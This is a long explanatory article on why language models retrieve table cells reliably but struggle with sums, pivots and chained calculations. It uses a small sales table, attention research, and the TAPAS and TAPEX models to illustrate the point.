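# Why language models look up table cells well but struggle with pivots and multi-step calculations

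## Looking up a cell and computing over a table

People increasingly use large language models to answer questions about tables, by pasting in a spreadsheet or connecting a database and asking in ordinary words. Researchers call this table question answering. Models often return the right number when it is already in a cell, but make mistakes when they have to add up values, compute a ratio, rearrange the table or chain several calculations.

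That can look backwards. For a person with a calculator, finding the right rows is usually the fiddly part and adding them up is a chore. It helps to have a table small enough to check by hand, so here are the sales of an imaginary company that sells tea and coffee in two regions:

| Region | Quarter | Product | Revenue | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Q1 | Tea | 120 | 10 |
| North | Q1 | Coffee | 80 | 5 |
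| North | Q2 | Tea | 150 | 12 |
| South | Q1 | Tea | 90 | 10 |
| South | Q1 | Coffee | 60 | 4 |
| South | Q2 | Tea | 110 | 10 |
| South | Q2 | Coffee | 70 | 5 |

(Coffee in the North has no Q2 row. Real tables have plenty of gaps like that.)

### Four requests on one table

To see how much revenue tea earned in the South in Q1, a reader finds the row with South, Q1 and Tea and reads 90 in the Revenue column. This is a *lookup*, where the reader matches a row and a column to get a value already in the table.

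The North's total revenue is the sum of the revenue in its three rows, 120 + 80 + 150 = 350. No cell in the table holds that total. Combining many cells into one value is called *aggregation*, and counts, averages and maxima are aggregations too.

A manager preparing a slide wants revenue by region, with one column for each quarter:

| Region | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 150 |
| South | 150 | 180 |

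This is a *pivot*. It turns the values of one column, here Quarter, into column headers and sums the rows that fall into the same new cell. The North's 200 is 120 for tea plus 80 for coffee.

The manager then asks how revenue per unit changed from Q1 to Q2. The North's fell 6.25%, from 13.33 (200 for 15 units) to 12.50 (150 for 12 units). The South's rose 12%, from 10.71 (150 for 14 units) to 12.00 (180 for 15 units). This is a *multi-step calculation*, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, so a small error early on can change the final answer. For example, rounding the North's Q1 revenue per unit to 13.3 gives a fall of 6.0% instead of 6.25%.

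### How much work each request takes

One way to compare the requests is to count the cells and numbers each one involves. Key cells, such as a row's region, quarter or product, determine whether the row qualifies, and value cells go into the answer. The count assumes a reader who checks every row, and it treats a running total as a number the reader has to keep in memory.

| Request | Key cells checked | Value cells used | Arithmetic operations | Numbers to hold on the way | Numbers in the answer |
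|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pivot | 14 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Multi-step | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 2 |

The multi-step calculation starts from seven revenues and seven unit counts. Six additions reduce these to eight totals, four divisions turn the totals into prices, and each of the two percentage changes takes a subtraction and a division. The reader has to hold the eight totals, the four prices and the two differences. It is a coincidence that the inputs, the operations and the values to hold each number fourteen.

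The lookup involves the most matching of the four and no arithmetic. It can also stop early. Once the reader has reached the row for South, Q1 and Tea, the three rows below cannot change the answer, provided that no combination occurs twice. A sum requires checking every row. If the reader skips the coffee row, the North's total comes out at 270 instead of 350, and 270 looks just as plausible.

The difference in work between the requests grows with the size of the table. If the company had two thousand products instead of two, in the same pattern, the table would have seven thousand rows. The lookup would still use one value cell, but the sum would take 2,999 additions and the pivot 6,996, and any mistake would make a total wrong.

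How much the reader has to keep track of also depends on the aggregation. *Data Cube* (Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 1997) sorts aggregations by how well partial results combine. Sums, counts and maxima combine easily. For example, the North's total for both quarters is its Q1 total plus its Q2 total. Averages are harder to combine because each part can cover a different number of rows. The North's average revenue per row is 100 in Q1 and 150 in Q2, which average to 125, but the average over its three rows is 116.67. Computing the correct average from partial results requires carrying a sum and a count. No fixed number of carried values is always enough to compute a median. The paper is about database engines, but anything that works through a table piece by piece has to do the same bookkeeping.

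In *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering*, Varriale, Cucumides and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,337 questions over 15 tables, separately varying the number of conditions that pick out the rows and the operation that follows. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, giving it the table as text and no ability to run code. Their F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit. Lookups scored 67 with one condition and 74 with three. Averages over a whole table scored 1, while averages over rows that met two conditions scored 29. Extra conditions made questions easier. They add matching but leave fewer candidate rows and fewer numbers to combine, and having more numbers to combine evidently hurt this model more than having more conditions to match.

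In the same test, the model did much worse when it had to produce many answers at once. It found the maximum of a whole column 63% of the time. When asked for the maximum within each group, it returned a complete set of correct values 5% of the time, and never when two columns defined the groups. The manager's slide also needs groups defined by two columns, region and quarter.

Another experiment, a control test in *TableRouter* (2026), removed the need to search by giving models exactly the rows they needed for 45 questions, nearly all of them counts. Adding statistics for those rows (count, sum, mean, minimum and maximum) gave Qwen2.5-7B 18 more correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B 15 more. The statistics usually contained the answer, so the gain measures how often these models miscounted even when given the right rows. The newer Qwen3.5-9B gained only about three answers, which could be chance.

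### Long tables, wide tables and plain text

The sales table is *long*, meaning that each row is one observation, in this case one product in one region in one quarter. The manager's slide is *wide* because it spreads one variable, the quarter, across the column headers. Statisticians tend to prefer the long form. In *Tidy data*, Wickham (2014) set out the rule that each variable should be a column and each observation a row. A wide table breaks this rule because Q1 and Q2 are values of the variable "quarter", not variables themselves.

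*Unpivoting*, also called melting, turns column headers back into values in a column, but it can't restore details that the pivot dropped. Unpivoting the manager's slide gives four rows (North Q1 200, and so on), but the units and the split between tea and coffee are still missing.

This is because pivoting usually combines rearranging and aggregating. The Python library pandas has a separate function, `pivot`, for rearranging alone. According to pandas' *Reshaping and pivot tables*, `pivot` accepts only data in which each pair of row and column labels occurs once, while `pivot_table` aggregates the duplicates. On the sales table, `pivot` by region and quarter would fail because the North has two Q1 rows. Adding Product to the row labels makes it work, but the result has eight cells for seven values, so the cell for Northern coffee in Q2 is empty. Filling that cell with zero assumes the company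 sold none, but the sales may not have been recorded.

Pivots are also unusual in that their columns come from the data, as Gray et al. pointed out. A query for total revenue has one output column whatever the rows contain. For a pivot by quarter, you have to read the Quarter column to know how many columns the answer will have, and pivoting on two columns with N and M distinct values can produce N × M new ones.

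*Auto-Tables* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) sampled hundreds of Excel spreadsheets and Wikipedia tables and found that around 30–50% were not in the form that databases expect, with one row per entity and one column per attribute. One of its examples is a wide table with a separate sales column for every day. A person can see the trend by reading along a row, but a SQL query for a 14-day average has to name fourteen columns. After unpivoting, the query can select those days with one condition on a Date column.

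When a language model reads a table as text, it receives a one-dimensional sequence of tokens (the word fragments that the model processes). Converting the table into this sequence is called *serialization*, and the usual formats are Markdown, HTML and CSV (comma-separated values). In CSV, the sales table begins `Region,Quarter,Product,Revenue,Units`, and its fourth data row is `South,Q1,Tea,90,10`. Counting from the start, the header Revenue is item 4 and the 90 in that column is item 24. Cells next to each other in a row stay adjacent in the sequence, but cells next to each other in a column end up five items apart, or fifty apart in a fifty-column table.

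### Ways of answering

A model can answer by selecting cells: it scores the cells of the table and returns the best match. *TabuLM* (2026), a model for the Kinyarwanda language, works this way. It is a table-pretrained model, meaning that it trained on tables before it trained on a table task. Selection suits lookups, whose answer, like 90, is already in a cell. It cannot produce a sum like 350 unless something adds up the selected cells afterwards, as the earlier model TAPAS can. TAPEX, another table-pretrained model, writes the answer out as text. TabuLM got 79% of its "aggregation" questions right against GPT-4o's 26%, but there were only about two dozen of these questions, and selection can answer them because they ask which name has the highest or lowest value in a column.

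In *direct answering*, the model receives the serialized table and the question and writes the answer without running code. It may reason at length first, and this still counts as direct answering because the model produces every intermediate number itself. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations this way on synthetic private-equity spreadsheets.

A *code-generating model* writes a program, and other software runs it. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), a survey, lists SQL, Python and special-purpose languages as the usual choices. For the North's total the model would write:

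`SELECT SUM(Revenue) FROM sales WHERE Region = 'North'`

The database does the adding, and the same line of code works for seven rows or seven thousand, so the model no longer does most of the work counted above. The model still has to choose the right column, condition and function, and a program with a wrong choice can run without raising an error.

An *agent* writes code in a loop, reads the results or error messages, and revises. *SleuthBench* (2026) set up six frontier models this way, with a Python tool and a stored copy of the table. It kept the table out of the prompt, citing 2024 research that found models on their own unreliable even at looking up cells, which is easier than computing over a table.

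Tabular predictors such as TabPFN are a different kind of model. They take rows with a known target column and predict that column for new rows in a single pass, without a question in words, as in *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026).

### Which models, answering how, fail at what

The claim that language models can look things up but can't pivot is testable only if it names the model, the way of answering and the operation. The FinSheet-Bench results come close to that level of detail. Across the ten configurations, all answering directly from CSV text, accuracy was 89.1% on simple lookups, 53.7% on aggregation and 19.6% on what the benchmark calls complex aggregation, a median of a ratio across funds. For the three best models, the figures were 93.6%, 76.2% and 33.3%.

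FinSheet-Bench classifies "How many funds are there?" as a simple lookup, although by the definitions above it is a count. It classifies "Most recent exit date" as aggregation, but the answer is a stored cell, much like TabuLM's highest and lowest values. The drop from lookup to median is far too large for relabelling to explain, but comparing "aggregation" scores across benchmarks is risky.

Overall scores further obscure the difference between lookup and computation. In *MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 scored 69.6% over 25 kinds of table task. About a quarter of the questions require code, so the score averages over ways of answering as well as operations. Scores can also depend heavily on whether a model uses reasoning. In FinSheet-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored 57.7% with reasoning off and 80.4% with it on, using the same prompts and spreadsheets.

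So the question is which kinds of model fail at which operations, and with which ways of answering. When an answer is wrong, we also need to find out why. If a model gives the North's total as 270 instead of 350, it may have missed a row or added incorrectly.

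## How a model finds a cell

A lookup requires no arithmetic, so a wrong answer means the model found the wrong cell or failed to copy the right one. Every sum and pivot also starts with finding cells.

### One lookup, step by step

Suppose the prompt contains the sales table as CSV, followed by the question of how much revenue tea earned in the South in Q1. The table becomes a sequence of 40 items, and the answer, 90, comes 20 items after its header. In the row-by-row layout that *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) defines, a cell in row i of a table with m columns is i × m items after its header, so the distance grows with every row.

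A language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Within a layer, *attention* scores how well the current token matches each token before it and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

As the model processes the row, the vector for the 90 can pick up the labels just before it (South, Q1, Tea) and the header Revenue. The same number can therefore have different vectors in different places. *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a 12 under the header Age and a 12 under Weight. By the end of the prompt, the last token's vector has picked up the words of the question. "South", "Q1" and "tea" match the row's labels, "revenue" matches the column header, and the cell whose vector carries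 all four gets the most weight.

If nearly all the weight falls on the 90, the mixture is nearly a copy of the 90's information, and the model writes "90". The model does no arithmetic and doesn't use 90 as a quantity, so the same steps would return a product name or a phone number.

Each layer runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and only a few heads copy tokens from the input. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked models about it. They scored each head by how often the token it weighted most was the token the model then wrote. Only 3–6% of heads did this at least a tenth of the time. Switching off the top 50 heads pushed scores on the test below 50 for every model, while switching off random heads lowered them much less. With the top heads off, the models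 still wrote fluent sentences but invented facts.

This score detects only word-for-word copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning. Table questions often need these heads, for example when someone asks about "sales" and the header is "Revenue".

### What attention does inside small models

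Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) traced attention in 16 open models on 2,000 samples from four public benchmarks in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*. Early layers spread attention across the whole table. Middle layers concentrated it on a few cells relevant to the question, and late layers increased the influence of those cells on the answer. The heads that mattered most on tables were largely the same as the copying heads from the 2024 work, which suggests that models read tables with the same mechanisms they use for other text.

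The paper's main example is a medal table with the question of which nation won the most gold. In the middle layers, Llama-3.1-8B's attention settled on the cell "China" and the header "Gold". Strictly, the question requires finding a maximum, but the table lists nations by rank with China at the top, so the model could have answered without comparing medal counts.

Attention patterns can be a by-product of whatever produces the answer, so Wang and colleagues also set all attention to the table to zero in one quarter of the layers at a time. Doing this in the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points across five models. TAMA, a Llama model with extra training on tables, lost 58.8 points when the first quarter was blocked and only 6.5 when the last was. The Qwen models lost a lot of accuracy whichever quarter was blocked, so the idea that late layers only amplify the information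 that earlier layers retrieve fits Llama better than Qwen.

They then took 200 lookup questions and listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15. This is a lenient test, since the whole sales table has only 35 cells. The listed cells matched the model's answer 53.0% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the list included the correct cell, Llama answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen 71.2%. The list missed the correct cell in 52.8% of Llama's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen's. In the remaining errors, the list included the correct cell but the model gave a different answer.

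These models are all small, with at most about 32 billion parameters. Within a family, the larger models kept their attention focused over more layers, so frontier models may be better at this. Outside researchers can't check, because the companies that run those models don't release their attention weights.

Concentrated attention can also fall on the wrong cells. In *From Table to Cell*, which introduces a table-reasoning system named TABALIGN, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,600 examples from eight datasets, with human-verified marks for the cells that matter to each question. They scored how well each model's attention ranked those cells above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-8B scored 0.623, meaning that a relevant cell got more attention than an irrelevant one about 62% of the time. The researchers also shuffled the rows five times and measured the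 standard deviation of the score.

| Model | Direction of attention | Agreement with people | Variation when rows move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Left to right | 0.623 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Left to right | 0.628 | 0.123 |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | Both ways | 0.639 | 0.123 |
| LLaDA-8B | Both ways | 0.677 | 0.074 |
| ModernBERT (149M) | Both ways | 0.569 | 0.046 |

Most chat models, like the two Qwen models, process text from left to right, so each token draws only on the tokens before it. If the Revenue column came before Product, the model would process the 90 before it reached "Tea". Shuffling the rows also changes which tokens come before each cell, even though the table means the same thing.

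LLaDA learned from the start to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and its attention agreed best with people, especially when under a tenth of the cells were relevant. But reading in both directions doesn't explain all the differences between models. DiffuLLaMA, which was converted from a left-to-right model, was no steadier than Qwen3-VL. ModernBERT was the steadiest but agreed least with people, though it is far smaller. Using LLaDA instead of Qwen3-VL to plan which cells to use, with the same model carrying out the plan, raised TABALIGN's average accuracy on six benchmarks modestly, from 87.75% to 90.62%.

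### Where lookup breaks

Early research found that language models have trouble with columns. In *Table-GPT*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) deleted one cell from each of 1,000 real tables and asked GPT-3.5 which row and column it was missing from. With the column separators left in place, the model named the right row 87% of the time and the right column 30% of the time. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised these to 91% and 51%. A row's label is a few tokens before the gap, but the column's header can be hundreds of tokens back. When the researchers asked which column held a value that occurred only once in the table, the model was right 46% of the time.

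Progress since then has been uneven. In *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables*, Pang, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models for cells by position, such as the contents of row 3. The models had two options for each answer, and most did little better than chance. In 2025, Xing and colleagues found that GPT-4o still struggled to retrieve one planted cell from a large table, especially from columns further to the right.

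More recent results look better. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a language model scored at or near the maximum at most table widths when it had to find one column among up to 60 others and copy from it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports features inside a language model that track the row and column number at the separators of Markdown tables. A model can therefore work out grid positions from plain text, whereas TAPAS receives them as part of its input.

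Headers with several levels are still hard. Suppose the manager's slide also splits each quarter by product. In CSV, the first lines are:

`,Q1,,Q2,`
`Region,Tea,Coffee,Tea,Coffee`
`South,90,60,110,70`

Two columns have the header Coffee, and the field above each is blank. To find Q1 coffee, the model has to work out that the Q1 above Tea also covers the column to its right. *RealHiTBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects 708 real tables with complications such as merged headers, indented row labels and nested tables. GPT-4o matched the reference answer on 60% of the fact-checking questions, which are closer to lookup, and 39% of the numerical ones. DeepSeek-R1 matched it on 71% and 70%.

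Prompting GPT-4o to write out the headers as a tree and then reason from the relevant part raised its fact-checking score to 64.5% and its numerical score to 53.3%. This suggests that GPT-4o probably got some of the numerical questions wrong because it had picked the wrong cells, though part of the gain may have come from working in several rounds, which the prompt also required.

Repeated values cause a different problem. South, Q1 and Tea each occur four times in the sales table, and only their combination identifies the row. A model that matches only two of the three labels could give a plausible wrong answer, such as 60 (South, Q1, coffee), 110 (South, Q2, tea) or 120 (North, Q1, tea). When Pang and colleagues examined 50 of their hardest questions, about 15% were hard because the wrong option replaced one cell with its neighbor. A second table with the same headers but different data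 also hurt some models, lowering Mixtral's score on questions about hierarchical tables from 65.6% to 57.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

Long tables make all of these problems worse, and the way attention calculates weights suggests one reason. It raises e to the power of each item's score, then divides by the sum of the results. If the 90 scores 6 and the other 39 items in the sales table score 0, the 90 gets 91% of the weight. In the seven-thousand-row version, the same scores would give it only about 1%, because 35,004 other items each take a small share. Its score would have to rise to 12.8 to get 91% again. Real models have many heads and don't score irrelevant items so evenly, but the right cell still has to outscore the others by more as the table grows.

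Models answer less accurately as tables get longer. On RealHiTBench, GPT-4o scored 56% on tables under 10,000 tokens, 40% on tables of 10,000 to 20,000 and 31% on longer ones. *RUST-BENCH* (2025) found that the scores of three models declined steadily between 10,000 and 85,000 tokens, lengths well within the models' input limits. Its questions often require several linked facts, so the decline reflects reasoning as well as search. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) found that, of several ways of answering, direct answering by language models lost the most accuracy as tables grew, and that every approach did worse on tables with more than 20 columns.

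### Does the format matter?

One way to deal with distant headers is to repeat them. In JSON, another text format, each row of the sales table includes the column names, as in `{"Region": "South", "Quarter": "Q1", "Product": "Tea", "Revenue": 90, "Units": 10}`. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON slightly outperformed Markdown and LaTeX overall and helped with lookups. JSON did worse on calculations that go through several rows in order, which the paper attributes to the extra formatting taking up attention.

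For small, flat tables, the choice of format matters little. *LTEM* (2026) compared six formats across five models, and plain CSV scored 80.8% against 81.3% for the paper's own extended version of Markdown. Wang and colleagues found Markdown and HTML usually within two points of each other, even though HTML's many tags spread attention more thinly in the early layers. The best format also depends on the model. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecoms documents, most models did best with HTML, but the Llama models did best with Markdown.

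The gaps between formats are larger when a format can't represent part of the table's structure. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on RealHiTBench's complex tables in four formats. It scored 53.1 on fact-checking with LaTeX and 51.2 with HTML, but 42.6 with Markdown and 42.8 with CSV. LaTeX and HTML can mark a header as spanning several columns, while in plain Markdown and CSV the model has to infer the span from blank cells.

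### Why the same attention doesn't produce a total

Attention suits lookups because a lookup has one target and the answer is already in the prompt. The attention weights also don't need to be precise. If the target cell contains 90 and gets only 60% of the weight, "90" can still be the most likely next token, which gives exactly the right answer.

To find the North's total, attention would have to cover 120, 80 and 150 at once. The weights add up to one, so equal attention gives each cell a third and produces a blend of the three vectors. Even if those vectors held plain numbers, the blend would be their average, 116.67. Getting from there to 350 requires the number of rows, which the blend doesn't contain, so some other part of the model has to do the counting and adding. Small errors in the weights would now change the answer too. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the blend is 117 and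 the total comes out at 351.

In the experiment with 60 columns, the model likewise copied from the right column almost perfectly but did badly when it had to combine thirty columns into a prediction. Wang and colleagues found related evidence in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized sub-networks. In the middle layers, the sub-networks most active on tables hardly overlapped with the ones active on math word problems.

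A model can get around the limits of a single pass by writing out its steps, which turns the North's total into three lookups with additions in between. In Wang and colleagues' tests, written reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Markdown tables from 62.2% to 67.2%. Written reasoning still depends on finding cells. When Wu and colleagues switched off the copying heads in a Mistral model, its written reasoning got much worse because it lost track of important information in the question. A model that found each cell 98% of the time, with independent errors, would find all three of the North's cells 94% of the time. In the table with seven thousand rows, where the North has three thousand cells, it would almost never find them all.

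## What table pre-training teaches and leaves out

Attention can find the North's three revenue cells, but something else has to add them up. Between 2020 and 2022, the leading systems for table questions were small models pre-trained on tables. One of them, TAPAS, selects the cells and leaves the adding to ordinary code. Another, TAPEX, trains on millions of database queries until it can write the total itself.

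Researchers compared these models mainly on WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of 22,033 questions that crowd workers wrote about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. Its questions involve comparisons, maxima, counts and a little arithmetic. WikiSQL, a larger benchmark, has simpler questions that mostly need filtering.

### How TAPAS selects and adds

*TAPAS* (Herzig, Nowak and colleagues, 2020) extends BERT, a Google model that reads a passage in both directions and was trained to fill in missing words. It flattens each table into a sequence, puts the question in front and gives every token extra vectors that record its place in the table. In the sales table, the 150 would get vectors for column 4, row 3 and rank 7, since it is the largest of the seven revenues. The rank is meant to help with questions about the highest or lowest value, because BERT splits numbers into fragments that may carry little information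 about their size.

In a shortened training run, removing the row and column vectors lowered accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 29.0% to 17.3%. Removing the rank vectors raised it slightly, to 30.7%.

To pre-train TAPAS, Herzig and colleagues collected 6.2 million tables from Wikipedia, along with nearby text, hid some of the words and cells, and trained the model to restore them. On new tables, TAPAS restored 74% of hidden word fragments but only 54% of hidden number fragments. Its wrong guesses at numbers were often close, but in one rugby table the guessed scores broke the rule that points for minus points against should equal the points difference. Filling in blanks teaches a model what sort of number belongs in a cell, which is different from calculating that number.

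After pre-training, the model trains on questions. For each one, it outputs a probability for every column, for every cell in the chosen column, and for each of four operations: none, count, sum and average.

The training questions come with answers but no record of which cells or which operation produced them. A search for combinations that produce the answer would turn up too many that do so by coincidence. If the answer is 5, for example, counting any five cells would give it. Herzig and colleagues avoided the search by treating each cell as partly selected, in proportion to its probability. Every operation then gives a number that changes smoothly as the probabilities change.

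Suppose that, partway through training, someone asks for the North's total revenue. TAPAS gives the North's 120 and 150 a probability of 0.95 each and the 80 a probability of 0.90. It also gives 0.10 each to the South's two tea revenues, 90 and 110, and zero to the South's coffee. With p for a cell's probability and v for its value, the formulas give:

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
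| Count | Σ p | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 3.0 |
| Sum | Σ (p × v) | 114 + 72 + 142.5 + 9 + 11 = 348.5 |
| Average | Σ (p × v) ÷ Σ p | 348.5 ÷ 3.0 = 116.2 |

TAPAS combines the three results in proportion to the probability of each operation, leaving out "none". If the probabilities are 0.8 for sum and 0.1 each for count and average, its prediction is 0.8 × 348.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 116.2 = 290.7.

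Training adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to the correct answer, 350. Raising the probability of summing would do that, but so would raising the probability of selecting any revenue cell, even the South's 60, so this question alone can't teach the model which rows belong to the North. Training on many questions over many tables evidently can teach it to pick the right rows. When Herzig and colleagues checked aggregations that TAPAS got right, it had selected the right cells in 96% of them.

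The blending happens only in training. To answer a question, TAPAS takes the most likely operation, keeps every cell with a probability above 0.5, and passes them to ordinary code. The code adds 120, 80 and 150 and returns exactly 350, whether the 80 had a probability of 0.90 or 0.55. If the 80 had a probability of 0.45, it would be left out and the total would be 270.

TAPAS can compute a correct average in training and still fail to produce one when it answers questions. If the North's three cells had a probability of 0.4 each and the others zero, the average in training would be the correct 116.67, so training would not adjust the probabilities. When answering, though, TAPAS would have nothing to average, because no cell's probability would pass 0.5. Herzig and colleagues tried better approximations, which helped a little, but few of their questions asked for an average.

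### One operation on one set of cells

TAPAS can produce the North's total because that is one sum over one set of cells. The manager's slide needs four sums, each over a different set. Someone could ask TAPAS four separate questions and copy the answers into a grid, but then the person has worked out the pivot's rows and columns, and TAPAS has only calculated the values.

TAPAS is even further from calculating the change in revenue per unit, which requires sums over two columns and then divisions. It has no division operation, and it can't use the result of one operation in another.

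Herzig and colleagues acknowledged this, giving the example "number of actors with an average rating higher than 4", which requires averaging each actor's ratings and then counting the actors who qualify. They also wrote that TAPAS handles only single tables that fit in memory. Its input limit was 512 tokens, and tables that didn't fit accounted for 10% of the errors they examined on WikiTableQuestions. In another 13%, TAPAS had selected no cells, and in 16% the answer was text that didn't appear as such in any cell. Only 2% required the difference between two numbers, such as how long a person lived.

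That 2% probably reflects the benchmark more than TAPAS's ability. The researchers found no errors caused by needing several aggregations, and concluded that most questions in such datasets are fairly simple. WikiSQL is simpler still. About 17% of its development questions involve a sum, average or count, but in more than 98% of those the operation applies to one cell or none, and summing one cell is the same as looking it up. TAPAS's scores of 83.6% on WikiSQL and about 49% on WikiTableQuestions are therefore weak evidence of how well it can add up a column.

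### How TAPEX learned to imitate a database

TAPEX builds on BART, a model that reads one text and writes another. It receives the table as plain text, with markers for the header and each row but no special vectors for rows and columns. It also has no fixed list of operations.

To pre-train it, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *TAPEX*, took about 1,500 tables from the training part of WikiTableQuestions and filled in SQL templates with their headers and cell values. For the sales table, one such query would be:

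`SELECT SUM(Revenue) WHERE Region = 'North'`

A real database engine ran each query. The model received the query and the table as text and was trained to write the engine's result, here 350. Liu and colleagues generated up to five million such examples, and pre-training took about 36 hours on eight GPUs.

TAPEX wrote the right result for 89.6% of nearly 20,000 new queries over tables it hadn't seen. Accuracy varied little with the operations in the query. It was 90.6% for queries with a filter, 89.9% with an aggregation, 87.3% with arithmetic and 84.2% with grouping.

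People don't ask questions in SQL, so the researchers next trained both TAPEX and plain BART on the questions of WikiTableQuestions. They compared the two on 500 of the benchmark's development questions, sorted by the operations needed:

| Operation | BART, no SQL pre-training | TAPEX | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 41.3% | 64.8% | 23.5 |
| Filter | 40.1% | 65.7% | 25.6 |
| Aggregate | 26.9% | 57.4% | 30.5 |
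| Highest or lowest | 46.3% | 64.3% | 18.0 |
| Arithmetic | 33.1% | 53.5% | 20.4 |
| Compare | 30.0% | 55.9% | 25.9 |
| Group | 49.5% | 66.7% | 17.2 |

Aggregation gained the most and finished 7.4 points behind plain selection. Going by this table, pre-training nearly closed the gap between looking up cells and computing with them.

However, most of those aggregations were probably counts. In *TaCube*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2022) sorted a larger set of development questions and found 709 counts, 41 differences, 40 sums and 10 averages. TAPEX got 64% of the counts right, but only 19% of the differences, 10% of the averages and 10% of the sums. It answered four of the 40 sums correctly, while BART answered one.

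Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on TAT-QA, a benchmark built from real financial reports, where arithmetic is much more common. TAPEX answered 3.5% of the arithmetic questions correctly and BART 2.6%. On questions about percentage changes, like the one the manager asked, TAPEX scored 0.6%.

### Imitating a database and being one

A database finds the North's total by going through the rows and adding the revenue from each North row to a running total. TAPEX writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece because it is likely given the query, the table and the pieces so far. Its network has 12 layers for reading and 12 for writing, regardless of the table's length. If the North had thirty rows instead of three, a database would do 29 additions instead of two, while TAPEX would still have 24 layers.

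This may also explain why models did so much better on counts than on sums. A count over a short Wikipedia table has only a handful of plausible answers, so a model can often get it right by estimating. A sum from a financial report could be almost any number, and every digit has to be right. When the answer is wrong, there are no intermediate steps to check, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, nobody can tell where the number came from.

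An accuracy of 89.6% is impressive for an imitation. A database engine that got one query in ten wrong would be unusable.

TAPEX tended to do worse on questions that needed longer queries, though its scores didn't fall steadily. Liu and colleagues graded development questions by the number of elements in the matching SQL query and tested a version of TAPEX trained on half a million examples. It scored 71.7% on easy questions, 56.9% on medium, 60.2% on hard and 42.5% on extra hard. Some of the drop may be because the questions also got harder to understand, as well as harder to compute.

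Large tables cause trouble earlier, because their text doesn't fit. Liu and colleagues list this as the first limitation of TAPEX and note that removing rows or columns to make a table fit would lower accuracy.

To avoid having the model do the arithmetic, Zhou and colleagues wrote ordinary code that computes sums, averages, differences and ratios a question might need, ranks them by relevance, and adds the top few to the model's input. A question about the North's total would then come with a line giving the sum as 350, and the model would only have to find it. TAPEX did much better when it could look up results instead of calculating them. Its score on the arithmetic questions in TAT-QA rose from 3.5% to about 50%, even though the precomputed results contained the right answer for only about 70% of those questions.

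*OmniTab* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) trained TAPEX further on two kinds of material. The first was real Wikipedia sentences with names and numbers blanked out, which the model had to fill in from a matching table. The second was questions in ordinary English that another model had translated from SQL. OmniTab reached 62.8% on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 60.1% for TAPEX with the same amount of extra training.

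The advantage was much bigger with few training questions. With 128, OmniTab scored 41.4% and TAPEX 25.2%. The real sentences helped most when the wording of a question had to be matched to the table, and the translated queries helped more with counts and nested conditions.

### Letting a tool do the adding

By 2024 there were two strategies. TAPAS used a short list of operations that code carries out exactly, while TAPEX had the model carry out an unlimited range of operations approximately. Mouravieff, Piwowarski and Lamprier (2024), in *Training Table Question Answering via SQL Query Decomposition*, looked for the best way to divide the work between the model and a tool.

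They broke each SQL query into a tree of small operations, such as choosing columns, comparing values, keeping the rows that match, grouping, aggregating and sorting. Then they trained versions of the same model to carry out different shares of the tree themselves and write the rest as instructions for a tool.

The best version chose the columns and rows itself and left everything after that to the tool. For the North's total, it would write 120, 80 and 150, then an instruction to sum them. Unlike in TAPAS, the instructions can build on one another, so the model can get revenue per unit from two sums and a division.

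Writing the values out again also helps, because the model can clean them up as it does so. Wikipedia cells often mix numbers with units or notes, which makes them hard for a database to process. In the researchers' tests, a system that translated questions into complete SQL queries scored 27.2% on the original tables and 54.3% after people had cleaned them.

The new model scored 61.4% on the benchmark's test questions, about the same as OmniTab's 62.1%, when scoring ignored units in the answers. Published scores for TAPEX on this benchmark range from 55.5% to 59.5%, so a difference of a point or two means little. The new model did better on questions that needed computing. The table has results for 500 development questions, of which 206 involved aggregation and 75 involved arithmetic such as subtraction. The last column is accuracy on all 500 after the researchers shuffled the cells within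 each column.

| Model | All questions | Aggregation | Arithmetic | All, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 52.6% | 43.7% | 30.7% | 42.6% |
| TAPEX | 55.2% | 38.8% | 44.0% | 43.4% |
| OmniTab | 58.8% | 47.1% | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Model selects, tool computes | 58.6% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 53.6% |

TAPAS beat TAPEX on aggregation despite being weaker overall, which fits the idea that code should do the adding. TAPAS was the worst on arithmetic, which its four operations don't cover.

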